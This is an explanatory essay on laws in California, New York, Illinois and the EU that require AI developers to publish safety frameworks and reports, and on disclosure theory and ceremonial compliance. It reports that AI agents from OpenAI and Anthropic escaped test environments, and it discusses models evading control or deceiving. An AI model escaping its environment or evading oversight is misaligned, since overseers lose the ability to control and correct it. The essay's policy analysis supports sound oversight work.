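# Mandatory reporting on AI developers' safety commitments and the risk of ceremonial reports

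## What developers promise and what the law makes them report

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These companies and many governments worry that such models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or escaping their developer's control. Since 2023, developers have published promises about how they will test for these dangers and what they will do if they find them. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require developers to write down such commitments, publish at least part of them, follow them, and report on some of what they find.

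Legislators adopted these duties to make developers more accountable, but developers may mostly produce documents that meet the letter of the law and leave out anything awkward. Which of these happens depends partly on what developers have to report and to whom.

### The documents

The central document is the safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws. In it, a developer says how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger promised safeguards once a model reaches them. These commitments take an if-then form. For example, the developer might promise that if tests show a model could substantially help a person with a basic science education make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until filters block such requests and security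 is good enough to keep criminals from stealing the model.

Frameworks usually cover much more than thresholds. The example framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has headings for monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, who is responsible for what inside the company, and preparing for serious incidents.

Developers publish a transparency report, which they often call a system card or model card, with a new model to summarise its tests and risks. They publish a risk report periodically, whether or not there is a new model, arguing how large the risks from their models are and giving their evidence. To find out whether a developer kept the commitment about biological weapons, a reader would have to look in one of these reports, since the framework only states the commitment.

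### From pledges to statutes

In July 2023, seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release, with outside help, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. Twenty companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine legal and voluntary schemes by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Neither set of commitments carried a legal penalty of its own.

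California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which builds on what the industry was already doing. In the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

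New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Accounts written before the amendment are now wrong on important points. The legislature replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The current wording is in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed as the third state on 6 July 2026, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

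The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration wants a light national law that overrides them, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July explains how to do so. Providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but most of the relevant companies have signed the Code.

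### The duties side by side

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the three state laws follow a common template. Each concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The European rules extend to smaller models and also cover harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

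| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | As enacted, from AGORA | As amended in 2026, from the New York State Legislature | As enacted, from the Illinois General Assembly | Code from the European Commission |
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heavier duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
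| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Same, with a framework that describes practice "in detail" | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form, plus an audit report | Summaries of the framework and of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What only government receives | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model report; reports of serious incidents |
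| Deadlines | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same, except that the state must agree to any other schedule and incidents are due within 72 hours | As in New York | Framework within 5 business days of adoption; model report by release, with some room for delay; incidents within 2 to 15 days, by severity |
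| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other law; the developer describes and justifies the cut and keeps the original for five years | Same | Same | Almost none in the regulator's copy; public summaries may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Same | Yearly assessment; change log with reasons; new version to the regulator within 5 business days |
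| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
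| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for company registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Some details of the state laws affect how much information the reporting duties can produce. In all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. Illinois's transparency-report duty has no start date of its own, and it requires summaries of assessments that developers carry out under a framework the state does not require until 2028. For a year or so, Illinois will probably rely on the frameworks that developers already publish for California.

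The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) counts only when it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Suppose a model broke out of a test environment and damaged another company's computers without hurting anyone. The developer would have to report that to California only if the deception clause applied or the damage exceeded $1 billion.

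The public will see very little of what developers report about incidents. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. State agencies will instead publish anonymised, aggregated accounts, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### What the EU AI Office can enforce today

The European duties applied for a year before anyone could punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and information, access and evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, order its withdrawal or recall, and impose fines. The Commission says that it prefers private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and that its formal powers are for cases where dialogue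 falls short.

A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, and clarified and widened the AI Office's supervisory role, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published while the package was still being negotiated, says the postponement does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. It also cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate.

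In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A provider that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December the Office had not gone beyond such requests. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said formal proceedings against the two companies over AI agents that broke out of test environments could open in December or January.

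### Plan, steps and result

A law can require a developer to report its plan, the steps it has taken, or evidence of the result. For the commitment about biological weapons, reporting the plan means publishing the if-then sentence. Reporting the steps means adding that the developer ran certain tests, brought in outside experts and installed filters. Evidence of the result would include the model's scores next to the threshold, the share of dangerous requests the filters stopped when skilled people tried to get past them, and proof that the filters were working on the day of release. Without evidence of the result, a reader cannot tell whether the developer kept its promise.

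Performance-linked disclosure is a duty to report both a commitment and evidence of whether the developer met it. The phrase is descriptive, and no statute has that name. Each of the four regimes only partly fits the description.

| What the duty demands | California, New York, Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Safety framework; justification for material changes | Safety framework with a change log |
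| Steps taken | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement; "other steps" taken to carry out the framework | Account of risk assessment and safeguards in the model report |
| Evidence of the result | Summarised results of risk assessments; incident reports; in Illinois, an audit report from 2028 | Test results and reasons for accepting the risk in the model report; incident reports; the AI Office's own evaluations |

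State law demands the most of a developer's framework, which must address ten listed subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of the developer's own internal use. Its other requirements are lighter. A large developer must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but California and New York do not require it to use any. Legislators in both states considered requiring outside checks, and CSIS traces how that requirement was removed from each bill before the final text.

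The states ask for "summaries" of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. None of the three laws sets minimum content for a summary, and the developer chooses the tests and thresholds. The results also concern the model's dangers, not whether the promised safeguards worked. A summary could accurately report that a model crossed a threshold but give no data on the filters that were supposed to be applied once it did.

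A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. But California and New York do not require it to publish evidence of compliance or list the times it fell short. The ban on misleading statements helps only partly, because a developer that says little about compliance makes few statements the attorney general could contest. The office that will administer New York's RAISE Act may consider adding reporting or publication requirements by rule.

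The European regime comes closer to performance-linked disclosure, at least to the regulator. In the model report, a signatory of the Code gives its evaluation results, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and names the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The yearly assessment of the framework must cover any instances in which the company did not follow it and explain why. The only counterpart to this requirement in the state laws is the Illinois audit. Outsiders, however, get at most a summary.

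Even when a regulator has full access, the developer still sets the standards it is judged by. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The problem is greater in the states, where the attorney general will often start from a summary.

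### Accountability and ceremony

To make a developer accountable, a report must let a reader compare the developer's commitments with its conduct and notice any breach, and it must reach someone who can respond. A regulator can ask questions, order a change or seek a fine. Customers, investors, journalists and researchers depend on the published version and have weaker means of responding, mostly criticism or taking their money elsewhere.

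Ceremonial reporting meets a duty in form but tells readers little about the developer's conduct and does little to change it. For example, a transparency report that reads, in full, "We assessed biological risk under our framework and found it acceptable" might well pass as a summary of an assessment and its results under SB 53, but a reader could do nothing with it. A long report can be ceremonial too, if it fills two hundred pages with test scores and never says which score would have stopped the release. A three-line incident notice, however, may be enough to start an investigation.

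Regulators in the states and the European Union have quite different means of following up on what developers report. California's SB 53 does not authorize regulators to inspect developers or evaluate models. The state's attorney general has to rely on the filed documents, general investigative powers and employees, whom the act protects when they report a violation. But developers must keep the unredacted originals for five years, which preserves evidence for a later case.

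A regulator can question companies whose reports are incomplete, as the European Commission did this autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments, as the law requires. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the reports still gave the Commission no overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The AI Office then asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. In California, SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but someone who finds a gap in a transparency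 report has no right to an answer.

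## Theory: when a duty to report reveals conduct and when it hides it

Readers can draw a conclusion from a gap in a transparency report even if they have no right to an answer. A developer with a good result has good reason to publish it, so a missing result is probably a bad one. Economists worked out this argument in the early 1980s for companies that sell products of uncertain quality. In its simplest form, readers learn everything the company knows, even if the law only forbids lying. Later economists and sociologists found many reasons this might not happen, a few of which apply only when reporting is compulsory. They were thinking of consumer goods, share prices, schools and employers, so applying their theories to AI developers takes some judgement.

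### Why silence should unravel

For the commitment about biological weapons, suppose a developer has measured the share of dangerous requests that its filters stop, a number between 0 and 1. It wants outsiders to think well of the filters. It can publish the number or say nothing, but it cannot lie. At first, outsiders consider every value equally likely.

Suppose only developers whose filters stop more than 90% of requests publish their results. The silent developers' results are then spread evenly between 0 and 90%, so readers credit each of them with the average, 45%. Every silent developer above 45% can do better by publishing. Once they have all published, the average among those still silent falls to 22.5%, and everyone above that has a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only developer with nothing to gain from publishing is one whose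 filters stop no requests.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that vague statements also fail to hide quality. Suppose a seller has a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says that it holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. The argument holds without competition or repeat customers, so it covers even a monopolist with a new product. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by withholding nothing.

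Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. SB 53 both bans misleading statements and imposes a duty to publish, so on Grossman's assumptions California needed only the ban. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion, because the result fails once disclosure is costly.

Unravelling also requires that readers know the developer has a result, can check what it publishes, notice what is missing, and reward good results. In the product models, buyers pay less for a dangerous product because it might hurt them. But most victims of a catastrophic AI incident would never have bought anything from the developer, and a customer who wants help with programming may pay just as much for a model with weak biological filters. In that case, unravelling could start only if the developer cared what regulators, investors or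 the press thought.

Readers may be too trusting even when money is at stake. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. According to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas full unravelling would have left almost nothing hidden. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react.

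### When the developer may have no result

When a report gives no filter score, a reader often cannot tell whether the developer ran the test. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without harming the business. In the resulting model, a manager may have no information, and an uninformed manager cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

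The filter example shows how much they can hide. Let *q* be the probability that a developer has a result, and suppose that developers publish results above some cut-off *x* and keep quiet about the rest. Two groups are silent:

- Developers with no result make up a share 1 − *q* of the total. Their filters are average, so their mean is 1/2.
- Developers with a result below *x* make up a share *qx*. Their results lie evenly between 0 and *x*, so their mean is *x*/2.

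Readers cannot tell the groups apart, so they credit every silent developer with the average over both:

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *qx*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qx*]

A developer whose result is exactly *x* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If silence earned it more than *x*, developers with slightly better results would stay silent too, and if silence earned it less, it would publish. The average must therefore equal *x*. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

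(1 − *q*)*x* + *qx*² = (1 − *q*)/2 + *qx*²/2

and collecting terms gives

*qx*²/2 + (1 − *q*)*x* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.

The positive solution is *x* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*)). Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general formula, which does not require results to be evenly spread. The equation implies the following for every 100 developers.

| Probability that a result exists (*q*) | Cut-off for silence (*x*) | Have no result | Hide a result | Publish |
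|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

When half of developers have a test result, a developer whose filters stop only 10% of dangerous requests can stay silent, and readers will estimate that they stop 41%. This hurts developers that never ran the test, because readers lower their estimate for them from 50% to 41%.

Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changes the number of developers that hide a result, but it raises the share of silent developers that are hiding something from about 29% to about 68%. Silence is therefore much easier to interpret when readers know that a test took place, even if they don't know the score. A law could give readers that knowledge by requiring a particular test, or a list of every test the developer ran. The state laws do neither, since they leave the choice of tests to the developer.

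An honest developer with no result would like to prove that it has none. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, doubt that it could hire an auditor to certify this, because a private auditor cannot be sure of finding a result that the firm wants to hide. Governments are better placed because they can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Similarly, the European AI Office's power to demand documents lets it find out whether a result exists, which an ordinary reader cannot do.

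### Costs, lawsuits and very long reports

A developer may have an innocent reason to stay silent, because publishing can do harm. For instance, a detailed account of how testers got past the filters could help criminals do the same. Smith's notes also cover this case. If publishing harms a developer by *c*, measured on the same scale as its result, it publishes only when its result beats the average among silent developers by at least *c*. If results are evenly spread and developers below a cut-off *x* stay silent, their average is *x*/2, so the cut-off satisfies *x* − *c* = *x*/2, or *x* = 2*c*. A harm of 0.1 therefore keeps every developer with a result below 0.2 silent, even when readers know that all of them have results. All four legal regimes allow some redaction from public documents for such reasons, which makes a gap harder for the public to interpret.

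Companies also publish bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. But in Marinovic and Varas's model (*No news is good news*, 2016), firms that risk litigation for hiding bad news also disclose less good news. Silence becomes more reassuring when hiding bad news is dangerous, so a firm in good shape has less need to speak. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out.

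Grossman worried about the opposite reaction, that sellers would disclose too much. Under a broad duty to disclose everything "material", anyone who suffers a loss can claim that the seller left something out. Sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer pick out what they need to judge quality.

Milgrom's paper shows that if a salesman has *N* findings but the buyer can absorb only *k* of them, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. A careful buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst finding reported, but a careless buyer will badly overestimate the product. Similarly, if a developer runs 20 independent tests with results spread evenly between 0 and 1 and puts the best five in its summary, every number in the summary will be true, but those five will average about 0.86, while all 20 average about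 0.5.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The discussion so far has taken as given whether the developer has a test result. But developers decide which tests to run, and a duty to publish affects that decision. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1985) describes what it calls a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

The reasoning is simplest when tests are free. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller might as well test its product, since it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers know this, so they assume that a silent seller has tested and failed, which gives sellers a reason to publish all but the worst results. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers infer that a law-abiding seller that reports nothing has not tested, so they treat its product as average. Testing now carries the risk of having to publish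 a bad result, and a seller content to be treated as average can avoid that risk by not testing.

In the filter example, with *q* at 0.5 and voluntary disclosure, an untested developer earns a rating of 0.41. If it runs the test, it has a 41% chance of a result below the cut-off, in which case it stays silent and still earns 0.41. Otherwise it publishes the result, which averages 0.71. Testing therefore raises its expected rating by 0.17, to about 0.59. Under mandatory disclosure, readers know that an untested developer has no result to hide, so they rate it at 0.5. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, and its expected rating is also 0.5. Since testing doesn't raise its expected rating, the developer won't run the test if it costs anything.

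Polinsky and Shavell studied a fuller version in which firms set prices and each pays a different amount to learn how risky its product is. Testing is still useful to a firm under mandatory disclosure, because knowing its risk lets it choose a better price. But testing is always worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives customers all the bad news firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and so brings out more good news.

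Polinsky and Shavell also compared liability rules. If firms must compensate customers for all harm, regardless of fault, customers stop caring about the risk, so the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference. If firms pay only when they are negligent, the original problem remains. Neither result applies neatly to catastrophic AI risk, where the injured might not be the developer's customers and the damage might exceed what the developer could pay.

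In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm learns from testing how dangerous its product is, but testing never helps make the product safer. This simplification matters more for AI, because developers test partly to find weaknesses they can fix before release. If a reporting duty discouraged testing, the public would lose some of those fixes as well as some information. But the need to find weaknesses also gives developers a reason to test that is unrelated to publicity, so they should be less easily discouraged than the firms in the model.

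Polinsky and Shavell agree that requiring the test as well as the report would work if regulators knew which tests to require, but they doubt that regulators know enough. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Regulators understand frontier models much less well than bicycles, so they are less likely to know which tests to require of AI developers.

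California and New York instead require a developer to follow its own framework. This gives the developer a legal reason to run the tests it has promised, but also a reason to promise fewer of them. The developer can also make its results less revealing by choosing the form of the test. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that when sellers choose what information a test provides, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A statement in a transparency report that a model "did not reach the threshold" is a result of this kind. It does not distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far below it. As an improvement, the paper proposes that a public authority raise the standard for passing.

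### Measured work and unmeasured work

A developer might run every promised test and report the results honestly, yet still neglect work that no report covers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding measured work can lead people to neglect other work. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop fostering what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

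In the model, an employee divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. The employee tires from total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on the other harder to give. If the employer pays for the measured task, the employee gives up the unmeasured one entirely, because only hours on the measured task earn money. Under a fixed wage, the employee will still willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

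In less extreme cases a small bonus may be right. When the employer can measure the first task perfectly, the best rate of reward for it is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂)

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the amount by which extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of still more effort on it. If both benefits equal 1 and the ratio is 0.6, the best reward is 0.4, less than half of what the measured task is worth. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable, the best reward is −0.2, and the employer should discourage the measured task.

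How a reporting duty affects an AI developer's other safety work depends on the sign of *C*₁₂. It is positive if reporting and other safety work compete for the same people. Skilled safety researchers are scarce, and preparing test results for publication leaves them less time to follow up strange behaviour that fits no test category. But the two kinds of work may also help each other. A team that has to write down why it considers a model safe may find a flaw in its argument. *C*₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding the measured task more strongly improves both. The theory cannot establish which effect is larger at a given developer.

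Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that the employer can reward the first strongly without distracting the second. A developer could follow this advice by setting up a compliance team to write the reports. That would protect the researchers' time, but it would also separate the people who write the reports from the people who know what happened.

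### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The multitask model applies even if the measure stays accurate. Pupils who score well may really have learned the material on the test, even if they have learned less of everything else. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws concern the further possibility that a measure stops being accurate once people have a reason to influence it.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a claim now known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about British monetary policy, where past relationships between the money supply and other economic quantities broke down after policymakers began to rely on them. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist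 Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is broader and more absolute than what Goodhart wrote.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a related law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention an example of corrupting an indicator, in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils answers to a state test in 1989.

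Suppose that in the past, filters that stopped more of the requests in a standard test also stopped more requests from real criminals. A developer then adjusts its filters until they catch every request in the test. The score rises to 100%, but a criminal who words a request differently may get through as easily as before. As Goodhart's law predicts, the score is no longer a reliable sign of real protection, and this can happen without anyone cheating. If the developer also moves its engineers from studying new methods of attack to raising the score, it distorts the safety work that the score is meant to measure, which is Campbell's second point.

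Both laws describe tendencies. They do not predict how quickly a measure will become unreliable or how much pressure that takes, and some measures remain reliable despite heavy use. A test is harder to game if outsiders write it, keep its questions secret and change them often. Published capability thresholds lack that protection because the developer knows well in advance which score will trigger costly safeguards.

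### Reporting as ceremony

The economic theories assume that a company reports to influence what readers think of a particular result. Sociologists of organisations instead start from the observation that many organisations adopt policies, offices and procedures because respectable organisations are expected to have them, with little evidence that they work.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called such expectations myths, meaning that people accept them without checking whether they help, not that they are false. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. But the expected structures may get in the way of daily work or contradict each other. The organisation then decouples them from its activities, displaying the structures while working as before. Close inspection would expose the gap, so inspection becomes rare,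 and insiders and outsiders rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith".

The theory predicts that AI developers' frameworks will come to resemble each other, with the same headings and similar thresholds, even if the developers' testing differs. A developer would benefit from having a framework because investors, governments and customers expect a serious developer to have one. Unlike people hiding a bad result, those who wrote the framework may believe in it completely.

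Vague laws make ceremonial compliance easier. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left the meaning of compliance unclear, emphasised procedures over results, and was weakly enforced. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed good faith and left managers a great deal of freedom. As these structures spread, they came to define compliance. In later work, Edelman and colleagues argued that judges had begun to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

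The state AI laws share the features that Edelman described. They require "summaries" without setting minimum content, they require more information about plans than about results, and their maximum penalties are small for companies with over $500 million in revenue. If Edelman's account holds for AI, developers will largely decide among themselves what counts as an adequate summary, and regulators will then adopt the common format as their standard. Martino Lena's complaint that developers set the definitions the AI Office enforces describes an early stage of the same process.

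Adding an audit may not help. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the rapid spread of auditing in Britain had produced more reassurance than knowledge. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, such as medical care or university teaching, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations learned to produce the records these audits required. When something went wrong anyway, the usual response was to ask for more auditing. The Illinois audits could also offer reassurance without much knowledge if auditors confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing biological risk but never ask whether it would detect a dangerous model.

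In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell separated two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule and does not follow it. For example, a developer promises to have outside experts attack its filters before release, then releases the model without doing so. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but there is little reason to think the rule serves its purpose. For example, the experts attack the filters for two weeks, as promised, but nobody knows whether that is long enough to find what a determined criminal would find in a year.

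Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders demanded more monitoring and evaluation. Organisations find it harder to ignore a rule when someone is checking, so they implement it, sometimes at great expense, whatever it achieves. This limits what performance-linked disclosure can reveal. Evidence about whether a developer kept its promise can expose policy–practice decoupling, but it cannot show that the promise was a good one. Showing that requires evidence about the danger itself, which is scarce because the catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent have not happened.

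### How symbols can harden into practice

A more hopeful view is that a company may come to keep a promise it made only for show. It has to appoint people to run the policy, and some of them will take it seriously. They acquire a budget, professional contacts and a written text to quote in meetings. Outsiders can quote the text too, and arguing against its own words embarrasses a company, so over time it may find keeping the promise easier than explaining why it hasn't.

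Some evidence from employment supports the part of this argument about staff. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Employers that made specific staff or committees responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the share of women and minorities in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did much less. The study is observational, and employers that appoint such staff may be more committed from the start. Still, the finding suggests that the structures Edelman described can have real effects if somebody is responsible for the outcome.

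Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), they argued that banks that had adopted the standard partly for appearances found it increasingly hard to back away from what they had said in public.

The state AI laws strengthen both kinds of pressure. A large developer must now follow its framework or risk a penalty, even if the framework began as public relations. An employee who sees the developer ignore its framework can report this to the attorney general with legal protection. The developer must also publish a justification for any material change, which makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly.

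But a developer that expects critics to hold it to its commitments can word them more vaguely, or revise the framework before a difficult release. A promise to "conduct appropriate testing" gives staff and critics very little to hold the company to. Symbolic commitments should therefore be more likely to become real constraints when they are specific, when someone inside the company has the authority to insist on them, and when outsiders can see whether the company kept them.

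### What an observer would see

The theories overlap, so a single observation rarely shows which one is right. A missing test result could mean that the developer hid bad news, avoided the test, kept back dangerous details, or had a policy that nobody followed. Counting all the tests the developer ran, including unpublished ones, would help distinguish these explanations, but often only someone with inside access can do this. If the developer tests as much as before but publishes only good results, it is withholding the others. A drop in testing after a duty to publish begins may mean that the duty discourages testing.

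| Theory | When it should apply | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Readers know a result exists, can check it and reward good ones | Nearly all results published, including poor ones |
| Hiding among the untested | Readers cannot tell whether a test took place | Good results published, poor ones missing; fewer gaps once outsiders know which tests took place |
| Limited attention | Reports contain more than readers can absorb | Very long reports with a favourable summary |
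| Disincentive to test | Results must be published but tests are optional | Fewer or less searching tests after the duty begins |
| Multitask problem | Reported and unreported work compete for the same staff | Better reported figures while unreported work declines |
| Goodhart's and Campbell's laws | A score triggers costs or rewards, and the developer can influence it | Scores improve on the known test but not on a new one |
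| Symbolic compliance | The law is vague, stresses procedure and has weak enforcement | Similar frameworks across developers, with large differences in practice |
| Audit as ritual | Auditors cannot judge the work directly | Favourable audits of procedures, with little testing of whether safeguards work |
| Policy–practice decoupling | Nobody checks whether the developer keeps its promises | Promised steps missing from internal records |
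| Means–ends decoupling | Outsiders check the steps but cannot measure the goal | Promised steps carried out in full, with no evidence that they reduce risk |
| Hardening into practice | Promises are specific, and staff or outsiders can insist on them | Practice moves towards the text over time, and the text does not become weaker |

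## Scoring studies: published evidence set against published promises

Researchers can check developers' promises by listing them, reading what the developers have published, and counting the promises that have evidence behind them. This requires no inside access, so researchers can cover many companies at once.

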